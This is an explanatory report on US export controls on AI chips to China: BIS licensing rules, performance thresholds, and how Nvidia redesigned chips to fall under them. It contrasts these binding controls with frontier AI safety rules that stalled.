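# US chip export controls as binding AI rules: why rivalry with China produced them while frontier safety rules stalled

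## AI chips, export law and the companies involved

US chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. AI chips, such as the H100 that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, are processors for training or running large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls in October 2022 and has changed them many times since. During the same years, legislators and officials also tried to place legal duties on the American companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those attempts failed, were revoked by a later administration, or left the duties voluntary.

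### The chip supply chain

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and running the model means calculating with them to produce an answer. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel, and AI chips specialise in this kind of work. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, a project at the frontier (the most advanced models of the day) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. One such chip, the H100, cost about $34,000 at its release. Chips and the computing time to run them made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI had a breakdown.

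Older chips are a poor substitute for new ones. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, and each generation also does more work per watt. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a leading chip for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release. A buyer who loses access to new chips can therefore use old ones for a while, but their cost disadvantage grows with each generation.

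Very few companies design these chips. Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares. Like Nvidia, AMD is an American company that has sold AI chips to China.

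Most of the designers rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture their chips. TSMC's plants, most of them in Taiwan, produce nearly all of the world's AI chips. The most expensive part of a finished chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies the processor wafers, packaging and memory as the main bottlenecks, all in short supply since 2023.

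TSMC and the memory makers depend on other firms' machines. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds it. Applied Materials, an American firm, also supplies equipment. Cadence Design Systems, also American, sells software that engineers use to lay out chips.

This concentration makes it easier for a government to restrict computing power, because chips are physical goods and nearly all of the advanced ones come from one company's plants. But most of those plants are outside the United States, so Washington needs either its allies' help or a legal claim over goods that foreigners make abroad, and it has used both. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands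 to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. After US controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### How a licence requirement works

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has handed part of that power to the President. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. The first comprehensive peacetime system followed in 1949, at the start of the Cold War. From 1952 the United States and its allies had a separate committee to coordinate restrictions on China. The main statute for civilian goods lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years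 presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) put them back on a statutory basis and, unlike the earlier statutes, has no expiry date.

ECRA covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" the export of items under US jurisdiction, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. This wording requires the President to act as well as permitting it. The provision applies to both Americans and foreigners, and it doesn't mention chips, AI or China. BIS fills in those details through the Export Administration Regulations, so it could write the 2022 chip controls without a new vote in Congress.

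Suppose that in November 2022 Nvidia had wanted to sell H100s to a company in Shanghai. Its lawyers would first have asked whether the export regulations covered the chips. The regulations cover exports from the United States, foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

The lawyers would then have looked for the chip on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS controls. Each entry has a code, and classifying an item means finding the code that fits it. In October 2022 BIS added the code 3A090 for chips above a set level of performance, which included the H100, and 4A090 for computers that contain such chips.

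Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. Those reasons and the destination country determine whether a sale needs a licence. To avoid naming countries one by one, BIS sorts them into groups. Group A contains members of various international export control arrangements, most of them friendly to the United States, while Group D contains countries that raise a particular concern. BIS's official table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, places China in D:1 (national security), D:3 (chemical and biological weapons), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). Russia and North Korea are also in D:5. The State Department, not BIS, decides which countries belong in D:5. The first chip controls applied to China by name, but later versions mostly refer to D:5 and add Macau, which is not in that group.

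Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the customer itself is located. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes agency guidance confirming this. For example, the rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

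The seller must also check the customer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on it. Each entry carries its own licence requirement, which can extend to goods that the seller could otherwise ship without a licence. China's National University of Defense Technology has been on the list since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers and related nuclear activities. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip design software to that university. One weakness of the list is that it covers only the parties it names. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS never listed Honor, and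 according to the Congressional Research Service the company went back to buying from American suppliers.

If a sale needs a licence and no exception applies, the seller must apply to BIS for the licence, which is government permission for a particular export. BIS judges the application under a review policy it has already announced. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, and some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials start without that presumption. In 2022 most applications to sell 3A090 chips to China faced a presumption of denial, so our imaginary sale of H100s would almost certainly have been refused.

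How licence applications are reviewed can matter as much as the licence requirement itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS applied a presumption of denial to sales to China of the H200, a stronger successor to the H100, until January 2026. It then moved to case-by-case review, with conditions, which gave Nvidia a real chance of getting the licence it still needed.

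### Foreign-made goods, foreign staff and rules that take effect at once

Four further legal devices recur in the history of the chip controls. The first is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item must meet two conditions to be covered. It must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Its destination or user must also fall within the rule's scope. In the best-known case, BIS expanded the rule in 2020 so that any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under US controls.

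In October 2022 the agency added a version for advanced computing chips bound for China. Nearly all such chips come from Taiwan, so the controls would have been far easier to avoid without it. The seller must have "knowledge" of the destination, but the regulations define that word broadly to include awareness of a high probability that the chips will go there. Officials may also infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

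A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. If sending certain manufacturing know-how to China would require a licence, an American company also needs one before sharing it with an engineer on its staff who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities, research institutes and medical and computer firms among the usual applicants. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status such as refugees, or basic research that scientists ordinarily publish. BIS chose not to apply the new licence requirements of October 2022 to deemed exports, as Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, told its staff. The first chip controls therefore largely did not affect foreign engineers already working at American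 firms, although BIS had the legal power to cover them.

BIS can also bind a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The agency uses these letters to require a licence for a stated item, customer or destination without issuing a general rule. BIS (2024) warned industry that ignoring such a letter is the same as breaching any other licence requirement and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. Nvidia received one in August 2022. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter, *Trade Matters* (2022), gave the legal basis as the risk that chips sold to China or Russia would be put to military use, and noted that BIS rarely used such letters. McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022) reported that Nvidia told investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales. BIS issued a general rule about six weeks after the letter. By autumn 2023 BIS was sending such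 letters more often, according to a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

An interim final rule takes effect at once, or nearly so, while the agency is still collecting comments on it. BIS can issue such rules because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to consult first. It released the October 2022 controls as an interim final rule on 7 October. Some provisions took effect that day and the chip restrictions two weeks later, according to *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The most recent example, from November 2026, covers remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not hold them. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure on "super intelligence", the term that official US texts have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive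 order of September 2026. The rule was filed on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS can withdraw its rules almost as quickly. On 29 September 2025, a month before comments were due, it extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. The change would have closed part of the gap described above, but BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

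### Frontier safety rules

A frontier safety rule places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to reduce severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Unlike a chip control, which applies to a sale, it applies to the building or release of a model, which may never leave the developer's own data centres. Under the lightest rules, a developer might have to tell the government which models it is training and what precautions it takes, or disclose serious incidents within a set time. Stricter rules require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and it may also have to let outsiders test the model. The strictest rules let a public authority block a release.

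Legislators also have to decide which developers such a rule should cover. One common criterion, as in the chip controls, is computing power. Epoch AI notes that several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a specified amount of computation.

Chip export controls and frontier safety rules both restrain American companies, and both respond to fears about what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands or without enough care. Nvidia received its letter in August 2022, and by 21 October a general rule on advanced chips was in force, with penalties for violations. Most proposals for frontier safety rules, over more than four years, produced no lasting legal duty. One explanation is rivalry with China. A rule that promised to hold back a competitor could win support that a rule restraining American developers at home could not. But the chip controls also had a statute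 in place since 2018, an agency with long experience in using it, and a physical product to stop. Their quick adoption does not by itself show which of these advantages mattered most.

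## What makes a rule binding, and whom the chip controls bind

A rule on AI is binding in law if it creates a legal duty, the government can punish a breach, and the duty applies without the consent of the people it covers. Whether it also binds in practice depends on whether it changes what those people do, which is a matter of evidence. A rule can meet all three legal conditions and change nothing, for example because no company is yet large enough to fall under it.

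Most regulation applies only to people who choose a particular activity, as Nvidia chooses to sell chips abroad, so the test of consent is whether a company can decline the rule and continue the activity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that developers could decline. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse of their models. A developer that stayed out would forgo only that protection and could go on building models, so the scheme would have legal consequences but would not be binding.

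Bindingness is also different from durability, which is how hard a rule is to undo. In January 2009 BIS issued an informal advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency reaffirmed this view in 2014 and narrowed it only in November 2026, almost 18 years after the original opinion. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was a full regulation that would have required licences worldwide for AI chips and for the weights of some models, but after four months BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The rule's collapse also made companies doubt older rules. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*, BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-headquartered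 customers in May 2026 because companies had asked whether the November 2023 requirement still applied.

A rule's target is the people who must change what they do. A rule can be strict and lasting yet place no duty on the companies whose conduct worries a policymaker, which matters a great deal for the chip controls.

### An accord, a reporting duty and a chip licence

A voluntary accord, such as the one of September 2026, is not binding, however seriously its signatories take it. If several AI developers sign an accord with the government and promise to let outsiders test their new models, they may change their conduct, since companies often keep public promises. But a developer can refuse to sign and continue as before, and the government cannot punish it for doing so.

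Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, went further. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the order required American companies to notify the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to share the results of their safety tests. They could not opt out, and the order relied on the statute it invoked, the Defense Production Act, for penalties.

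The reporting duty was therefore legally binding on AI developers, but it had little effect on their conduct at first. In February 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company that filed its reports could still train and release what it liked. A president can also revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

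A chip licence resembles an agreement in that the seller asks for it and accepts its terms, which can be detailed. Under conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a company selling certain AI chips to China may ship no more than half as much of each product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely.

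Nvidia's duty comes from the ban on shipping without a licence, which it cannot escape by declining to apply for one. A breach can bring civil or criminal action, as BIS (2025) warned in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The controls have also changed conduct. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into chips, BIS's October 2023 definition covered the relevant chips, after which widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. The smuggling is evidence that enforcement is weak, but also that the rule has some force, because buyers would not need to smuggle chips they could buy lawfully.

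### One sale, from Nvidia to a Chinese AI company

Suppose that in December 2026 Nvidia sells 2,000 H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor resells them to a local data centre, which rents computing time to an AI company in Beijing. Both Singapore firms are locally owned.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters such as Nvidia have needed a licence to send advanced chips to five countries (Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) because of what BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Nvidia could ship the chips to an American company's data centre in Singapore without this licence if it met certain reporting requirements.

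Nvidia must also check its customers. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips, or a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. If Nvidia knows that the data centre will supply the Beijing company with a significant amount of computing power, it needs a licence for that reason too, wherever the data centre is.

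The distributor is a foreign company reselling the chips within Singapore. It still needs a licence unless Nvidia's licence already covers the resale, because US export law continues to apply to the chips abroad, including when they are transferred within a foreign country. Building the chips into servers made mostly of foreign parts would not remove this requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the new control on data centres applies however small the American share of the finished product.

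The data centre ships nothing, and until November 2026 it could generally have rented computing time to the Beijing company without a licence, unless it knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It now needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, even if it takes on the customer long after the chips arrive. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

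The company in Beijing exports and transfers nothing when it logs in, so the new rule places the licence duty on its suppliers. If they break the law, the company could still lose its computing power. BIS also warned in 2025 that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies when those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the foreign parties have not violated the regulations.

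The chip rules do not require anyone in this chain to test the finished model for dangerous abilities or to report what it can do. They mainly determine whether the Beijing company gets the computing power. The new data-centre control does depend partly on the model's purpose, since it exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those used by online shops.

By contrast, an American developer that buys 100,000 H100s for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, because no chip leaves the country. The chip rules also place no safety duty on the developer, even though its cluster has more than 130 times the computing power at which the Singapore operator needs a licence to serve a Chinese customer. The 2023 executive order would have required the developer to report the cluster's location and total computing power, because the order covered sufficiently well-connected clusters capable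 of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The order has since been revoked, so any such duty must now come from another law.

### Trade denial or governance of AI

Judging by these two cases, the chip controls are trade denial, in which the government withholds a product from a rival but does not restrict AI development at home. The official reasons fit this reading. When BIS revised the controls in October 2023, it explained in the Federal Register (2023) that advanced chips would help military adversaries pursue their goal of surpassing the United States and its allies in military capability.

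The controls also fit poorly with common definitions of AI governance. Ball describes frontier AI governance as ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe, secure and reliable. He lists tasks such as making models resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards), monitoring for illicit use, and giving the government access to models before release. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for these tasks, and the chip controls require none of them.

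A common reply is that the controls do bind large American companies and cost them revenue. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls them the "toothier part" of American frontier AI regulation, compared with the 2023 executive order. The controls bar Nvidia from selling its best products to some willing buyers, and they place similar limits on American makers of chipmaking equipment.

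The controls bind individuals too, through a restriction on "US persons". The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone physically in the United States. Long before the chip controls, the export regulations barred US persons from supporting certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities abroad without a licence. BIS can also notify people that another activity might amount to such support and therefore needs a licence. In October 2022 it used the regulations to notify all US persons that helping advanced chipmaking in China could contribute to these weapons and so required a licence.

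According to Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues (2022), of the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Chinese plants originally covered by the restriction included those making processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or more advanced, NAND flash with at least 128 layers, and certain DRAM. A US person who knows that an item is going to such a plant may not ship it there without a licence, even if the item falls outside US export law. Because the seller's nationality is enough to trigger the restriction, it also covers foreign goods made without American technology, which the foreign direct product rule does not reach.

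BIS never applied the restriction to clerical work such as arranging shipments, as the National Law Review noted of the 2022 version. By August 2026, it had also excluded individuals working for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries, unless Chinese owners held a majority, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. An American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker can therefore service machines that the same engineer could not service as an employee of a Chinese chipmaker. The exclusion covers only individuals, so an American equipment company remains bound.

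In its 2025 policy statement, BIS applied the same idea to AI training. A US person may need a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that helps to train a model for a Chinese company, if the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This comes closer to regulating AI development than a limit on chip sales does, because it restricts help with training. But the duty depends on the client and the model's intended use, so the statement would not require any safety precautions from an engineer doing the same work for an American developer.

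These restrictions show that the US government has been willing to impose costs on American companies and workers. They are weaker evidence of its willingness to restrain American AI developers, which buy chips rather than sell them. Some of the rules protect those developers' supply. Under the January 2026 conditions, a seller must show that exports to China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The government has also used export law directly against an American developer, in the order against Anthropic's models, but that is a different use of the law from the chip controls.

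### Chips as a way to govern AI

Another reply to the trade-denial argument is that a rule on chips governs AI because AI depends on chips. Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for this in February 2024. The 19 researchers, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than the other things that go into an AI model. They named four properties:

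- **Detectability:** training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that consume a lot of power, which are hard to hide.
- **Excludability:** a chip is a physical object, so a supplier can keep it from someone. Keeping people from an algorithm that is already public is much harder.
- **Quantifiability:** officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
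- **Supply chain concentration:** a few companies dominate several steps of production.

Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs and with the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
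| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They also argued that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. A copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, so a government would struggle to find every copy once someone had published or stolen the weights. A model could also cause harm while only its developer was using it. Regulating compute would let a government act earlier, for example by requiring reports on large training runs, keeping a register of AI chips, or requiring several parties to approve a risky run before it could start.

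Sastry and colleagues listed export controls among existing examples of compute governance, without endorsing them. They warned that broadly denying other countries technology could worsen international tensions and encourage those countries to make their own chips, and they called for research into more refined alternatives. Their paper therefore supports treating chip controls as a kind of AI governance, but most of the safety measures it proposes would need further rules. Their comparison of compute with uranium helps show why. A ban on uranium exports to a rival may limit how many reactors the rival can build, but it doesn't make reactors at home safer.

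Later critics have questioned how long compute will remain a useful point of control, mainly because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 10<sup>25</sup> two years later at the lower rate, and less than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> at the higher rate. A government would have to keep lowering its threshold, and dangerous training could eventually move to clusters too small for anyone to monitor. According to the paper, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough for such training.

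Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and to fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A model can also perform better if it uses more compute while answering, such as by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in thresholds based on training compute. Ball argues that "reasoning" models gain much of their ability in a later stage of training, so some thresholds written before these models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. He therefore prefers rules that apply to whole companies.

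These criticisms apply more strongly to the 2023 reporting duty than to the chip controls. A developer that shifts computation from training to answering may escape a training threshold, but it still needs chips, and BIS wrote the November 2026 rule with both training and running models in mind. Greater efficiency weakens both kinds of rule, since a Chinese company that needs fewer chips loses less from a ban.

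*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* responds to the efficiency problem by arguing that better algorithms help everyone, so those with more compute will very likely stay ahead. On this view, governments can concentrate on the moving frontier instead of defending a fixed limit. This makes the case for compute controls stronger when the aim is to stay ahead of a rival than when it is to prevent a particular danger permanently. Chip controls can help US developers keep a lead over China's even as both sides improve. A lead is less useful if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, because developers with less compute may be able to build one a few years later.

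The chip controls are binding AI governance in that they impose enforceable duties on suppliers and affect who can build advanced models, but they do not regulate how American developers build or release those models. Frontier safety rules differ from the chip controls both in whom they target and in how they relate to China. Rivalry with China is therefore one possible explanation for why the controls became binding, and another is that chip sellers may have been easier to regulate than AI developers. Two kinds of cases can help separate these explanations, those in which the government used export law against a developer and those in which supporters of a safety rule presented it as a way to compete with China.

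## What the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 prohibited

The is-informed letter Nvidia received in August 2022 named the A100, then its main data-centre chip, and the forthcoming H100. According to Converge Digest's *US Blocks Shipments of NVIDIA's A100*, it also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. McGregor reported that a similar order barred AMD from sending its MI250 to China but still allowed it to sell the older MI100 there.

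The restriction initially threatened Nvidia's engineering as well as its sales. A day after Nvidia disclosed the letter, the government authorised the exports it needed to continue developing the H100, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). The government also let Nvidia fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. In October, BIS replaced these company-specific limits with a threshold for every seller.

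### The October 2022 threshold

The new chip entry in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered only chips that met two conditions. The chip's connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding links to memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to reach at least 4,800.

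Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip's raw speed depends on which length the maker quotes. Multiplying speed by bit length largely corrects for this. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The A100 scored 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions.

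Connection speed matters because developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and must repeatedly exchange results with others before it can continue, so slow connections delay training. The condition also kept fast graphics cards for gamers out of the new entry, because their links to one another are much slower.

### Supercomputers and chip plants

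A Chinese buyer could still build a powerful machine from many chips below the threshold, so BIS also required a licence for chips and certain other items that the seller knew were for a supercomputer in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

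A limit on a whole system is harder for a seller to apply than a limit on a chip. One commenter pointed out that the owner of a smaller installation could quietly expand it with other suppliers' parts. When BIS revised the rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it replied that sellers should evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business, and that it would add more supercomputer operators to the Entity List.

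The 2022 rule required licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on that list. The organisations included national supercomputing centres, universities and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

China could also replace the banned chips by making its own, so the rule restricted chipmaking too. BIS added an entry, 3B090, for certain advanced manufacturing equipment. It also required a licence for any item under US export law, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant above a set level of sophistication. A similar control covered items for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. BIS later confirmed that it took an "expansive view" of which items counted as used in these activities.

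BIS made some allowance for foreign companies with operations in China. It reviewed licence applications for chip plants case by case if the plant's owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, and generally presumed it would refuse the rest. Until April 2023, companies from outside China could also keep assembling and testing controlled chips there for customers elsewhere. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, roughly 1,600 of them under the new entries for chips and computers.

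Companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip threshold in 2023.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia got below the 2022 threshold by slowing the connections between its chips. In November, a month after BIS released the rule, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were already advertising the new A800. Its connections carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. The other main specifications were the same or almost the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On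 Chip Exports*. A chip needed a licence under the new entry only if it met both conditions, so the A800 did not need one despite its score of 4,992.

The 2022 rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could not comply through a software setting that a customer might reverse. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met "the U.S. Government's clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia redesigned the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Fortune (2023) described both chips as tweaked versions of Nvidia's flagship processors, relabeled for the Chinese market.

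An analyst quoted by Lee called the slower connections a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips. But the A800 kept its full arithmetic speed, and connection speed matters only while chips are exchanging data. Engineers can also arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or calculate while they wait. By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the threshold offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. By then the original limit had been in force for about a year, and Nvidia had been selling the redesigned chips for most of it.

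### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 rule dropped connection speed altogether. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, told clients that a chip would now need a licence if it met the new performance limits, however slow its connections. BIS kept the 4,800 cut-off, renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP) and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

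MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add calculations per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Chip makers sometimes advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS ignores that figure and uses the highest speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations listed in the maker's manual or brochure, so officials do not have to test the chip.

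A limit on TPP alone would have invited another workaround. Suppose a company divided an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a quarter of its TPP of about 15,824. Each would score 3,956 and fall below the limit, but a buyer could put four of them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, and the formula uses its area in square millimetres. A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same. The rule counts only the area of processor dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing, so a company can't lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with older technology.

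The two measures produced the following limits for data-centre chips bound for China:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| Other combinations | | Neither, under this entry |

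In the notice tier, the seller told BIS about the planned export and waited 25 days while officials considered the security risk. If they did not object, the seller could ship without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and sellers could use the notice procedure for those above it. In a filing about the rule, Nvidia listed the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, among the chips it covered.

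BIS also extended the limits to more places. It added Macau in January 2023 because of the risk that goods would pass through it to the rest of China, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The October 2023 chip rule added most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, to make it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips through them. BIS generally presumed that it would approve sales to these countries, but not sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries there.

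The rule did not restrict Chinese companies from renting supercomputing power abroad, although a commenter had warned about this and BIS agreed that it could undermine the controls. BIS asked for further comments but did not issue its remote-access rule until November 2026, more than three years later.

### Why the H20 needed no licence

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the H100's basic design but did much less arithmetic. The formulas give these results for the A100, H100 and H20:

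| Chip | Trillion dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The speeds in the table already count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so multiplying them by 16 gives the TPP. For the H20, 148 × 16 = 2,368, and dividing by 814 gives a density of about 2.9. The H20 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same there.

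The A100 and H100 exceed a TPP of 4,800, so they need a licence whatever their density. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, so its slower connections no longer exempt it. The H20 is well below 4,800 but above 1,600, so the rules for it depend on its density. That density is 2.9, below both the 5.92 that would require a licence and the 3.2 that would require notice for a chip of its speed. The lower density limit of 1.6 applies only from a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32 points, or just over 1%.

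The limits left Nvidia little room to make a faster chip of this kind. At a TPP of 2,400, a data-centre chip would need a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, almost twice that of the H100, to keep its density below 1.6. In practice, a chip built on a single die the size of the H100's therefore had to stay below a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under that limit.

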